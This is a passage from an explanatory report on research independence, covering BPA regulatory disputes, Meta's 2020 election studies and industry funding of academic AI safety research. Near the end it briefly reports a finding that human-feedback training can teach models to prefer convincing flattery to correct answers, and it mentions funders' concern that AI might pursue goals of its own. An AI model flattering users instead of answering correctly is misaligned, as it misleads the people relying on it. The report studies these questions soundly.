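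Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) questioned whether the change in these cells was harmful and whether it applied to people. It calculated its own limit of 200 nanograms, 1,000 times higher than EFSA's but 20 times lower than the 2015 figure, as BeverageDaily's *‘Bisphenol A in food is a health risk’* (2023) reported.

Whether ordinary diets look dangerous depends on which limit is used. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* gives EFSA's 2015 estimate that the average adult takes in 129 nanograms of BPA per kilogram of body weight a day from food and drink. That is about 645 times EFSA's new limit, but only about two-thirds of BfR's. Adults with high exposure take in 362 nanograms per kilogram a day, which is above both limits.

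The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which regulates drugs, also objected to EFSA's approach. It argued, among other things, that BPA had not affected Th-17 cells in CLARITY-BPA. But according to the commentary on the agencies' conflict, nobody in the programme had measured those cells. CLARITY-BPA could not have found the effect, so the lack of a reported effect is not evidence against EFSA's limit. This does not resolve BfR's separate doubts about whether the effect matters to human health.

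Scientists have established that BPA can act as an oestrogen, that most people carry traces of it, and that following laboratory rules doesn't guarantee a sensitive test. They have not settled whether the amounts in a normal diet cause disease. *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* (2025) notes that regulators in North America, Australia and Asia see no significant risk at current intakes, while EFSA sees a health concern.

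EU and US laws differ accordingly. The European Union's ban on BPA in food packaging took effect in July 2026. The United States bans it from baby bottles and infant-formula packaging but has no nationwide ban for other food packaging. A bill introduced in Congress would create one, as Rachal (2026) reported in *Bill in Congress targets ‘forever chemicals’ in food packaging*.

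## Meta's 2020 election studies: research on a company's terms of access

A scientist who distrusts an industry test of BPA can buy the chemical, choose another strain of mouse and run the experiment again. Outsiders can't repeat an experiment on Facebook this way, because only its owner, Meta, can change what users see. In 2020 Meta agreed to run experiments with academics on whether Facebook and Instagram affected Americans' political views around that year's presidential election. The academics took no money from Meta, but they depended on it for data, engineering and access to users.

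### Who chose the researchers and approved the designs

Meta had already shared data with academics through a programme called Social Science One. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that researchers waited almost two years for the data and had produced several papers before anyone discovered that a large share of users was missing. Nothing indicates that Meta left them out on purpose, but the researchers had no independent source to check the data against.

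Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who both had existing ties to Meta, led the outside team for the election project. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that Stroud and Tucker had selected 15 more researchers for their expertise. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the pair could choose only people who had already worked with Meta through Social Science One.

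Meta paid for the research. The lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plans and the text of the papers, and Meta could not block publication, as Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) explain in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication.

Accounts differ on how far Meta controlled the designs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say every experiment needed Meta's approval. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics controlled the research design but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. Some of the academics had wanted to invent new features and test whether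 they reduced polarization. Meta refused, so the experiments could show what happened when people lost an existing feature but not whether a redesigned Facebook would be better for politics.

### What the experiments found

The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, and three of them described experiments. Allcott and colleagues published another experiment in May 2024. The table draws on *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), which Iyer has since updated.

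| Change to Facebook | Effect on what people saw or did | Effect on attitudes and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of the usual ranking | Less time on Facebook, more untrustworthy content, less uncivil content | No significant change in polarization or knowledge |
| No reshared posts | Less political news | No significant change in polarization, but less knowledge of the news |
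| About a third less content from politically like-minded sources | Less uncivil content and misinformation | No measurable change in eight political attitudes |
| Account deactivated before the election | Less political participation, mainly online | No significant change in polarization, but less knowledge of the news |

The remaining paper from July 2023 analysed which political news reached 208 million American users. Liberals and conservatives saw largely different stories, and most misinformation had a mainly conservative audience.

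The null results came from samples large enough to detect small effects. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, seven of the eight estimated effects on attitudes were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The researchers could have detected a change of 0.019 standard deviations in affective polarization, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party. This is strong evidence that showing people fewer like-minded posts for three months did little to change their attitudes.

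The study is much weaker evidence about the effect of using Facebook for ten years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that polarization may build up slowly and would not necessarily reverse during a short break. People who leave Facebook also still live among people who use it, so its effects on others may still reach them. Wagner thought an election campaign was probably the least likely time to see polarization fall. Allcott and colleagues had themselves cautioned that a longer break, or one that everybody took together, might have different effects.

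Clegg wrote that the findings added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner replied that nobody serious had blamed social media alone, and that some of Clegg's claims went beyond the papers. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker objected.

### Independence by permission

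Wagner observed 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that future collaborations should not copy the arrangement, because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta.

One of his main concerns was the academics' access to the data. They could check the computer code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but they did not have the raw records of individual users. Academics working with Meta usually get those records by becoming temporary employees. These academics had declined such jobs to avoid financial ties, and so had less access to the data.

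The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. The academics working on one *Science* paper asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After the journal had accepted the paper, one of them said it was a pity they hadn't had such data, and a Meta researcher replied that another team on the project was using some. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Several of the academics gave a more favourable account to the Columbia Journalism Review, which reported that Meta had provided virtually everything they requested and had not tried to influence the research.

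Meta also influenced the order in which the papers appeared. Its researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first, and told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to show large effects. They had good practical reasons, since the experiments were easier to analyse and leading journals favour causal evidence, and the academics agreed. But the early papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarization, while a broad study of what circulated on the platform had to wait. Papers from the project were still coming out in March 2026, when *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) appeared, more than five years after the election.

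A company that controls the data can determine the question even when academics write the analysis plan. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a later project in which Meta and the Center for Open Science, a non-profit organisation, are giving four laboratories data on teenage users. The laboratories can't ask which posts the teenagers saw, so they can't look for harm from content related to eating disorders. Meta's own researchers had found that such content made up 10.5 per cent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 per cent for other teenagers.

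### The feed that changed during the experiment

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested a feed that showed the newest posts first against Facebook's ordinary ranking algorithm. They found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithm's feed than in the chronological one, which made the algorithm appear to protect users from misinformation.

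Around the election, however, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit harmful content, which Guess and colleagues did not report. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (September 2024) that these measures had changed the control condition during the experiment. They used a separate Meta dataset to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of these views was about 24 per cent lower than in the surrounding months.

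A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the algorithm's average is 59. If the measures cut the algorithm's share by 24 per cent from 3 November until the experiment ended, and did not affect the chronological feed, the algorithm would have averaged about 68 without them, and the gap between the feeds would have been 32 per cent instead of 41. If the measures had applied throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22 per cent. In both cases, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown a smaller share of untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

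The 24 per cent figure is uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from any user with two or more reports of misinformation. The study periods overlap only partly, and a surge of false claims about the election could have affected the estimate.

The timing of the measures is also unclear. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, says that a leaked congressional memo, which he helped to write, describes only 12 of the 63. Some reduced a post's distribution in proportion to how likely Meta's software rated it to break the rules, so Facebook would cut distribution by 40 per cent for a post rated 40 per cent likely to incite violence. On 30 November, Meta stopped demoting posts with keywords related to voter fraud, and in early December it ended the proportional reductions. It brought both back after the attack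 on the US Capitol on 6 January. So some of the measures lapsed before the experiment ended, and Bagchi and colleagues' single four-month period combines times when they were on and off.

Other measures probably began before 3 November. Iyer recounts that a later paper from the election project found that views of the most widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the vote, which the researchers attributed partly to the emergency measures. If they were right, Bagchi and colleagues compared the period after the election with a baseline that the measures had already lowered, and may have underestimated their effect.

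Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results. They replied that they had warned readers the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

They have a good case that the experiment was sound as a comparison of the feeds people received. Meta assigned users at random, and the emergency measures don't undo that. But readers can't learn from a general warning about other ranking systems that the system in the study had changed. Someone who wants to know what Facebook's algorithm does in an ordinary month needs that information. The change also matters for the findings on polarization, because the algorithm might have influenced people differently with the emergency measures switched off.

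Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to fitting air filters in a factory only while someone is measuring its pollution. The comparison describes the problem readers face, but it is unfair if it implies that Meta acted because of the study. The company had an obvious reason to limit false claims during a disputed election, and *The Wall Street Journal* had reported on its emergency plans in October 2020. Bagchi and colleagues note more generally that the academics had to register their plans in advance, while Meta had no duty to record changes to its algorithm. A company that wanted to look good could therefore alter its product during a study without breaking the study's rules.

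### Which results count as significant

Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate a strict threshold with a result from the deactivation experiment, an effect on votes for Donald Trump that was no longer statistically significant after correction. Meta paid participants $150 to stay off Facebook for six weeks or $25 to stay off for one, and the researchers compared the two groups.

Allcott and colleagues reported in their abstract that leaving Facebook may have reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but that the effect missed their preregistered threshold. They had registered the threshold in September 2020, before the final survey, and applied it to every test.

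Their method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. In the basic version, researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and multiply each by the number of tests divided by its rank. With ten tests, a p-value of 0.015 becomes 0.015 × 10 ÷ 1, or 0.15, if it is the smallest and the others are far from significant. If two other results have smaller p-values, it becomes 0.015 × 10 ÷ 3, or 0.05. Allcott and colleagues used a refined version and called a result significant if its adjusted value, Q, was below 0.05.

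| Effect of leaving Facebook | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Less knowledge of recent news | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Less trust in political information on Facebook | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Better at telling true claims from misinformation | 0.012 | 0.132 |
| Fewer net votes for Trump | 0.015 | 0.076 |
| Less affective polarization | 0.049 | 0.189 |

All five results would be significant at the usual threshold without correction. The three that lose significance after correction are the ones most likely to have embarrassed Meta, since they suggest that Facebook might spread false beliefs, affect votes and make people more hostile. The correction also depends heavily on how researchers group their tests. The result for spotting misinformation has a smaller p-value than the one for votes but a larger Q, which can happen only if the two results belonged to different groups.

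A strict correction was still reasonable because the researchers tested many outcomes on two platforms, and a false report that Facebook had swung votes towards Trump would have been hard to take back. The estimated effect on polarization was also tiny, at 0.031 standard deviations. At least one unwelcome finding remained significant after correction. A 2025 working paper from the project reported that leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state, though the corresponding result for Instagram was not significant after adjustment.

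Bak-Coleman and colleagues' objection to the more lenient rule in Meta's well-being study is still valid, even if each rule was defensible in its own paper. Readers can avoid relying on either rule by looking at each effect's size and uncertainty, which don't depend on the threshold.

### Industry ties in leading journals

The election project was one collaboration, and its ties to Meta were public. In the January 2026 preprint *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some of their sister journals to find out how common such ties are.

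They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from these companies, or published with their employees. They searched OpenAlex, a public database of academic papers, and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, then checked the funding and employment ties by hand. They counted a tie if it fell within the journal's disclosure period for competing interests, which ranges from three years at *Nature* to five at *Science*.

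By this definition, 49 per cent of the articles had an industry tie, but readers could have identified one from the article itself in only 20 per cent. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie that the researchers thought the authors should have disclosed.

A tie in this sense can be slight. An article counts if one of its authors wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee three years earlier, even if the article is about Facebook. Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had a tie, but about half of all three-person teams picked at random from them would include at least one author with a tie. So the 49 per cent figure doesn't mean that companies paid for half of the research.

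However, when the researchers checked the CVs of academics who had edited the articles, they found that the public sources they had searched showed only 14 per cent of the years of company funding. They are not releasing their data because it would identify individuals, so other researchers would have to rebuild the data set to check the results.

The ties were concentrated in a small group. For each author, the researchers added up the years of funding from, or collaboration with, each of the four companies. The top 10 per cent of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total. Some concentration is inevitable when most authors have no ties, but the people in this group were also prominent. Authors who wrote six or more of the articles almost always had a tie. Among articles with an academic editor, about a third had an editor with recent industry ties.

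The researchers then grouped the articles by how much their reference lists overlapped, which produced five topics. Industry ties were about as common in three of these (mental health, social networks and political behaviour) as in the whole collection. They were more common in work on misinformation sharing, which often consisted of experiments on why people share false headlines, and less common in work on platform dynamics, such as how a network's structure affects what spreads. A company might well prefer research on mistakes its users make to research on the design of its product.

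But the pattern doesn't show that company money caused the difference. The companies may have supported people who already studied headlines, which would be industrial selection, or researchers may have moved to the topic because grants were available. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. Ties could also be rarer in work on platform dynamics for reasons unrelated to company preferences, if mathematical modellers need less help from companies than experimenters do.

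### What European law gives researchers

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to obtain data without a company's invitation. To study "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, they can apply under Article 40 for internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator decides whether they qualify. They must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. Detailed rules for these applications took effect in October 2025. Platforms must also give eligible researchers access to publicly available data, such as posts.

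A company can still ask the regulator to amend a request for internal data if granting it would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the law an essential first step but warn that the delays and poor data of Social Science One could recur. The law covers risks within the EU, so it would not entitle anyone to data for a study only of an American election. Jackson noted in October 2024 that Congress had not passed an equivalent law and that Meta had no research partnership for that year's US election.

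The European law gives researchers a right to data but not to run experiments. They could ask for records of what Facebook's algorithm showed people before a European election and of any emergency changes to the algorithm. They would still need Meta's agreement to test the effects of a different feed by assigning it to some users at random.

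## Academic AI safety research: what developers fund and make possible

Anyone with an account can put questions to ChatGPT or Claude and record the answers, whereas outsiders can't change Facebook's feed without Meta's help. University researchers who study AI models therefore start out less dependent on developers, the companies that build and train the models, than researchers who study Facebook's feed are on Meta. But they still need developers for records of what people ask the models, for access to the inner workings of closed models, and often for money and computing power. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the cost of data, computing power and talent has concentrated cutting-edge AI research in private firms. Many academics now work on AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause harm and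 how to prevent it, and some get help from the firms whose products they are worried about.

### Grants with named topics

In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. OpenAI said in *Superalignment Fast Grants* that it was particularly interested in weak-to-strong generalisation (how a powerful model learns from a weaker supervisor), interpretability (what goes on inside a model) and scalable oversight (using AI to help people check the work of other AI). It also mentioned honesty, resistance to attack and several other topics, and said the list was not complete.

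Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was OpenAI's partner in the programme. A forum post, *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, claims that at least half of the money came from his philanthropic venture Schmidt Futures, while OpenAI publicised and ran the grants. If so, OpenAI paid for at most half of the research whose topics it set.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI share the cost of the AI Safety Fund, which they launched in October 2023 with a group of philanthropists and more than $10 million (Meridian Institute, *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund*, 2023). The four companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the fund, but the Meridian Institute administered the grants.

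The fund approached researchers itself for the first round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. It issued open calls for the second round in late 2024 and received more than 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, who shared more than $5 million, an average of more than $450,000 each. Only four were universities, and the others included Apollo Research and SecureBio, which specialise in testing AI models.

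| Programme | Topics named | Who chose the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment grants, 2023 | Control and understanding of superhuman AI | OpenAI |
| AI Safety Fund, first round, 2024 | Methods for testing the abilities and risks of advanced models | The fund, by invitation |
| AI Safety Fund, second round, 2024–25 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), synthetic content | Reviewers whom the Forum's announcement does not name |

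None of these headings covers bias, copyright, medical advice or emotional dependence on chatbots. The call on agents did invite work on "oversight and accountability in deployment" (Tel Aviv University notice, *RFP*, 2024), so the fund didn't ignore what happens after a model's release. It also invited work on authenticating AI-generated media, but none of the 11 project titles mentions the subject.

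Unlike the cigarette makers' research council, which spent most of its money on work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, these programmes pay researchers to look for dangers in the sponsors' own products. OpenAI suggested building a lie detector for AI, which might catch OpenAI's own model lying. But the calls for proposals concentrate on what a future model might do by itself and what a malicious person might do with a model. A study showing that normal use harms ordinary customers would threaten current sales more directly, and a researcher who wanted to investigate that would probably have to find funding elsewhere.

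The AI Safety Fund has some safeguards. Its call for biosecurity research, *AISF Biosecurity RFP* (2024), said that criticism of the funders would not rule out an award and referred applicants to a conflict-of-interest policy. The fund pays only for research on models that developers have already deployed, so grantees can work without secret access, but they can't use the money to find a danger before a model is released.

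In June 2025 the Meridian Institute, which had administered the AI Safety Fund, announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, took over, so the fund no longer has an outside administrator. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent problems. Narrow calls may use a small sum well, but they leave researchers less room to propose questions that the funder hasn't thought of.

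### Fellowships, joint posts and computing power

OpenAI's 2023 programme also offered graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants for its grants didn't need experience in alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and OpenAI said it was especially keen to bring new people into the field. Such funding can change what people study, which goes beyond industrial selection, in which a company supports researchers for what they already do. A student who switches to interpretability because a fellowship pays for it may stay with the topic for decades.

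Some senior researchers hold posts at a company and a university at the same time. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, give the example of the Vector Institute in Toronto, whose faculty has included a vice-president of Google and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. Governments provide most of the institute's money and industry provides about a third. Abdalla and Abdalla say the institute has been largely quiet about ethical problems involving its funders, though they concede that the funding may not be the reason.

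Developers can also give academics computing time, free use of a model, or early access to one. These gifts may matter more than cash to a laboratory that can't afford to run a large model thousands of times. They are harder to trace than grants because researchers may leave them out of a paper's acknowledgements.

### Terms of use and a safe harbour

A developer's terms of use can discourage research on dangerous behaviour in particular, even if the developer wrote them only to stop criminals. A researcher has to accept these terms even if she needs only an ordinary account. To measure how often a chatbot will help write a fraudulent email, she has to ask it for fraudulent emails, perhaps thousands of times in slightly different words, and her requests will look much like a criminal's to the developer's monitoring software. If the terms forbid such requests, the company can close her account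 halfway through the study, and her university's lawyers may advise her not to start. She would not face these risks if she were studying whether the chatbot explains photosynthesis correctly.

A *safe harbour* is a legal protection for people who follow certain rules. Here it would protect researchers who test models in good faith and handle what they find responsibly. To be of much use, it would have to protect them from having their accounts closed as well as from lawsuits, since they need access to the models to finish their studies. Someone would also have to decide who counts as a genuine researcher, and if developers did, they would again be choosing who may study their models.

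In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) propose safe harbours as part of a larger scheme for sharing companies' records of how people use their models. They argue that firms keep these logs private because evidence of bias or manipulation could be used against them in court. Under the scheme, verified academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. The law would protect firms that share and researchers who investigate, and would punish misuse. They base the scheme on the American rule that banks must report suspicious transactions but can't be sued for reporting them in good faith.

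Even a complete safe harbour for testing would not replace the logs. The researcher in the example could learn how often the chatbot agrees to help with fraud, but not how many people ask it to.

### What companies and universities study

Strauss and colleagues also tried to measure which questions researchers neglect. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington). They classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.

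The researchers divided credit for joint papers by author, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half a paper. By this measure the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but the companies' papers averaged 78 citations each, against 22 for the universities' papers. Safety made up about 16 per cent of the companies' output, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'.

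The companies' safety work concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, which Strauss and colleagues treat mainly as research on models before release. Ethics and bias were far more prominent in the universities' work. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with eight high-stakes topics, most of them about real-world uses of AI. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of academic ones matched. These are shares of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers. The table gives the fractional counts and the percentages calculated from them.

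| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) | 38% |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) | 18% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) | 55% |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) | 38% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) | 28% |
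| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) | 94% |

Medicine, misinformation and finance account for the whole gap between universities and companies. The other five topics combined made up a slightly larger share of the companies' papers (2.9 per cent) than of the universities' (2.2 per cent), because the companies focused more on accuracy. Companies have a commercial reason to stop their chatbots inventing facts. The gap in medicine may exist because several of the universities have medical schools and the developers don't.

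The small overall gap is hard to explain if commercial incentives caused the neglect of these topics. Universities don't sell chatbots, so if companies were avoiding the topics to protect their products, academics should have taken up many more of them. Academics may have been unable to because the companies have the logs, or unwilling to because their grants and future jobs depended on the same companies. Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by the authors' employers, not by funder, so a Stanford paper that Google paid for counts as academic. Their data would look much the same whether or not company money had changed what universities study.

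Besides commercial motives, they also blame a philosophy of existential risk, which gives priority to unlikely but catastrophic events and treats the model itself as the main source of danger. They think this philosophy spread through company laboratories and then into university centres. If so, some academics work on the topics developers favour because they share the developers' fears.

### What the keywords and the classifier miss

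The keyword search matches some papers that aren't about risks. The word "hospital" matches papers on software that summarises patients' notes, and "financial" matches papers on models that predict share prices. Judging from the last column of the table, only about 40 per cent of the matching papers were safety research. The search also misses papers that use other words. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, but their search terms for behaviour were words such as "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). An abstract about loneliness and companionship might contain none of these words.

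To find the safety papers, Strauss and colleagues first searched for words such as "risk", "control" and "testing", which kept about half of the collection. They then used an OpenAI model to screen those papers by title and abstract, which removed about two-thirds of them. A model also assigned each safety paper to exactly one of eight categories. The category for risks after release explicitly included sycophancy, but the model put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment or in other categories. The researchers noticed this and counted those papers separately, but they don't report how often human readers would have agreed with the model about the other papers.

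The line between research before and after release is also uncertain. Two AI models classified between 15 and 35 per cent of the testing papers as dealing substantively with problems after release, and left many papers unclassified. The split was about the same for companies and universities.

The researchers excluded system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models and in which they sometimes discuss risks such as persuasion. They also did not search Meta's website. They included a famous OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations, only in an earlier version with no citations recorded, so the citation counts understate OpenAI's influence. These omissions don't undermine the broad finding that both groups published little on these topics. But the difference between 4 and 6 per cent is small enough that another list of keywords could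 enlarge or reverse it.

### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla made the best-known case that technology companies influence academics as tobacco companies did. They took four reasons for a company to fund universities from the history of tobacco: to look socially responsible, to influence what universities decide, to influence what scientists study, and to find academics who will be useful in public debates. They looked for parallels among 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. For example, leaked documents showed that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

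They also searched for the funding history of 267 computer science professors at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77, or 52 per cent, had received a grant or award from one of the companies at some point. The figure for all 267 could be from 29 per cent, if none of the other 118 had such funding, to 73 per cent, if all of them did.

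Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 58 per cent (19 of 33) had received company money. Abdalla and Abdalla conclude that the companies can influence what these professors work on. But the share was the same among all professors working on AI, so there is no sign that companies singled out the ethicists. The study also did not compare the topics or conclusions of professors with and without company money.

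The percentages rise when past jobs and student funding count as ties. By that definition, 84 per cent of the professors with known histories had a tie, as did 32 of the 33 who wrote on ethics. Even a summer internship fifteen years ago counts. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, seems to overstate the first figure. It states that 84 per cent of computer science professors receive industry funding, but the figure covers only professors at four elite universities and includes ties from any point in their careers.

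Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge the limits of the analogy. They don't claim that technology companies mean to manipulate anyone, because litigation revealed the tobacco companies' intentions and no comparable set of documents exists for technology companies. They accept that many people think technology has done more good than harm. They also say that they chose tobacco partly to provoke a gut reaction, because academics who read early drafts refused to believe that funding could sway them. The choice may have drawn readers' attention, but disgust at cigarette makers isn't evidence about Google.

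The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich raised a more basic objection in a comment on the Princeton post, which had shown that technology companies were among the most frequent sponsors of the leading conferences. He saw no evidence that the companies controlled the research agenda. They had hired so many professors, he suggested, that academics might be setting the companies' agenda instead. He also noted that universities, governments and industry all want AI that is more reliable, private and secure. Company money can do little to distort the choice of research topics that all three would have chosen anyway. Dietterich made an exception for questions about power and the effects of AI on society, for which developers' grant calls offer the least. On those questions, he thought academics had to act as a counterweight to industry.

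### How much AI research companies pay for

The share of research funded by industry is much lower when measured by counting papers than by counting professors. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and looked for funders in the acknowledgements. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10 per cent of the papers, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51 per cent. The rest named no funder. The companies' share reached 11 per cent in 2020 and fell to 9 per cent in 2022.

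This is compatible with Abdalla and Abdalla's 52 per cent, because their figure counts a professor who received one Google award in 2012 as funded for life, even if 99 of her 100 papers had nothing to do with Google. The paper count understates company funding, because it misses money that authors didn't acknowledge and probably most gifts of access. Its data also stop in 2022 and leave out NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences, because the database did not cover it.

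Twelve per cent of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of papers with no funding. The company-funded papers also cited one another more than other papers did, but only by about 2 per cent. The study covers AI research in general, not safety, and high citation rates don't prove that the funding made the papers influential. Companies may fund good researchers, or give them enough computing power to do work that others want to cite.

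### Why academics might choose the same topics anyway

Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025), in *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, interviewed 90 university researchers about how they deal with industry. The researchers used companies' interest to pursue their own goals, but sometimes put the companies' goals first. They had also absorbed some commercial ways of thinking, such as a preference for results that work at large scale and in many settings. A researcher with this preference may decide against studying how one hospital uses a chatbot, even if no company has asked her to.

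Academics may not notice how their own tastes have changed, but the findings make it harder to see them as passive recipients. Companies were also not the only ones encouraging industry investment. Berman and colleagues found that national research funders and university leaders did too.

Lack of time and money is a simpler reason for the shortage of research on people who use AI. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle to studies with human subjects, followed by lack of money and difficulty finding participants. One interviewee had designed a $300,000 experiment on how people work with AI but gave it up after losing a grant. Another said a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000.

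Training and status also mattered. Technical researchers valued human studies less than social scientists did, and some interviewees had supervisors who discouraged such work. Most participants came through a single conference. Those who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in human studies than their colleagues, so the survey may understate resistance to them.

These obstacles would exist even if developers did nothing to create them, and they could explain much of what Strauss and colleagues found in universities. They also give funders more influence over which studies get done. If a study of chatbot users costs $300,000, it will happen only if somebody decides to pay for it, whereas a student with a laptop can decide alone to do a $1,000 study. An average grant from the AI Safety Fund would have covered the abandoned experiment. Two of the fund's 11 projects compare how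 people perform with and without AI, and both are about security.

### Expertise, public benefit and other funders' agendas

Developers have a reasonable case for taking part in this research. They employ many of the leading experts and have models that nobody else can examine fully. Alignment research can also benefit both the public and the company, since a model that reliably follows instructions is safer and easier to sell. Company researchers also publish unwelcome findings. Strauss and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found that human feedback, a standard part of training, can teach models to prefer convincing flattery to correct answers.

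Because alignment research can also help sell products, it would attract company money even if nobody worried about catastrophe. That is harmless as long as other funders support the questions that don't improve a product, but philanthropists don't necessarily do so. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research from a large American grant-maker, is framed around the risk that advanced AI systems might pursue goals of their own, much as OpenAI's call was. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that awards about $5 million a year, funds only four areas, including brain technology for AI safety. Schmidt helped to pay for both OpenAI's grants and the AI Safety Fund, so philanthropic money isn't always separate from the developers' programmes.

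Critics of AI developers have sponsors too. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropic backer of the AI Safety Fund, also helped pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues. These researchers work for a project that campaigns for disclosure by AI companies, and their study recommends more disclosure. These ties are no reason to dismiss their counts, which other researchers can check, but suspecting only researchers with company grants would be inconsistent.

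Other funders can broaden the agenda. A 2024 guide for grant applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas*, includes the question of what new threats from AI agents can't be dealt with before release, which is close to the gap that Strauss and colleagues describe. Companies can also fund research but let others choose the questions, as in the Alignment Project.

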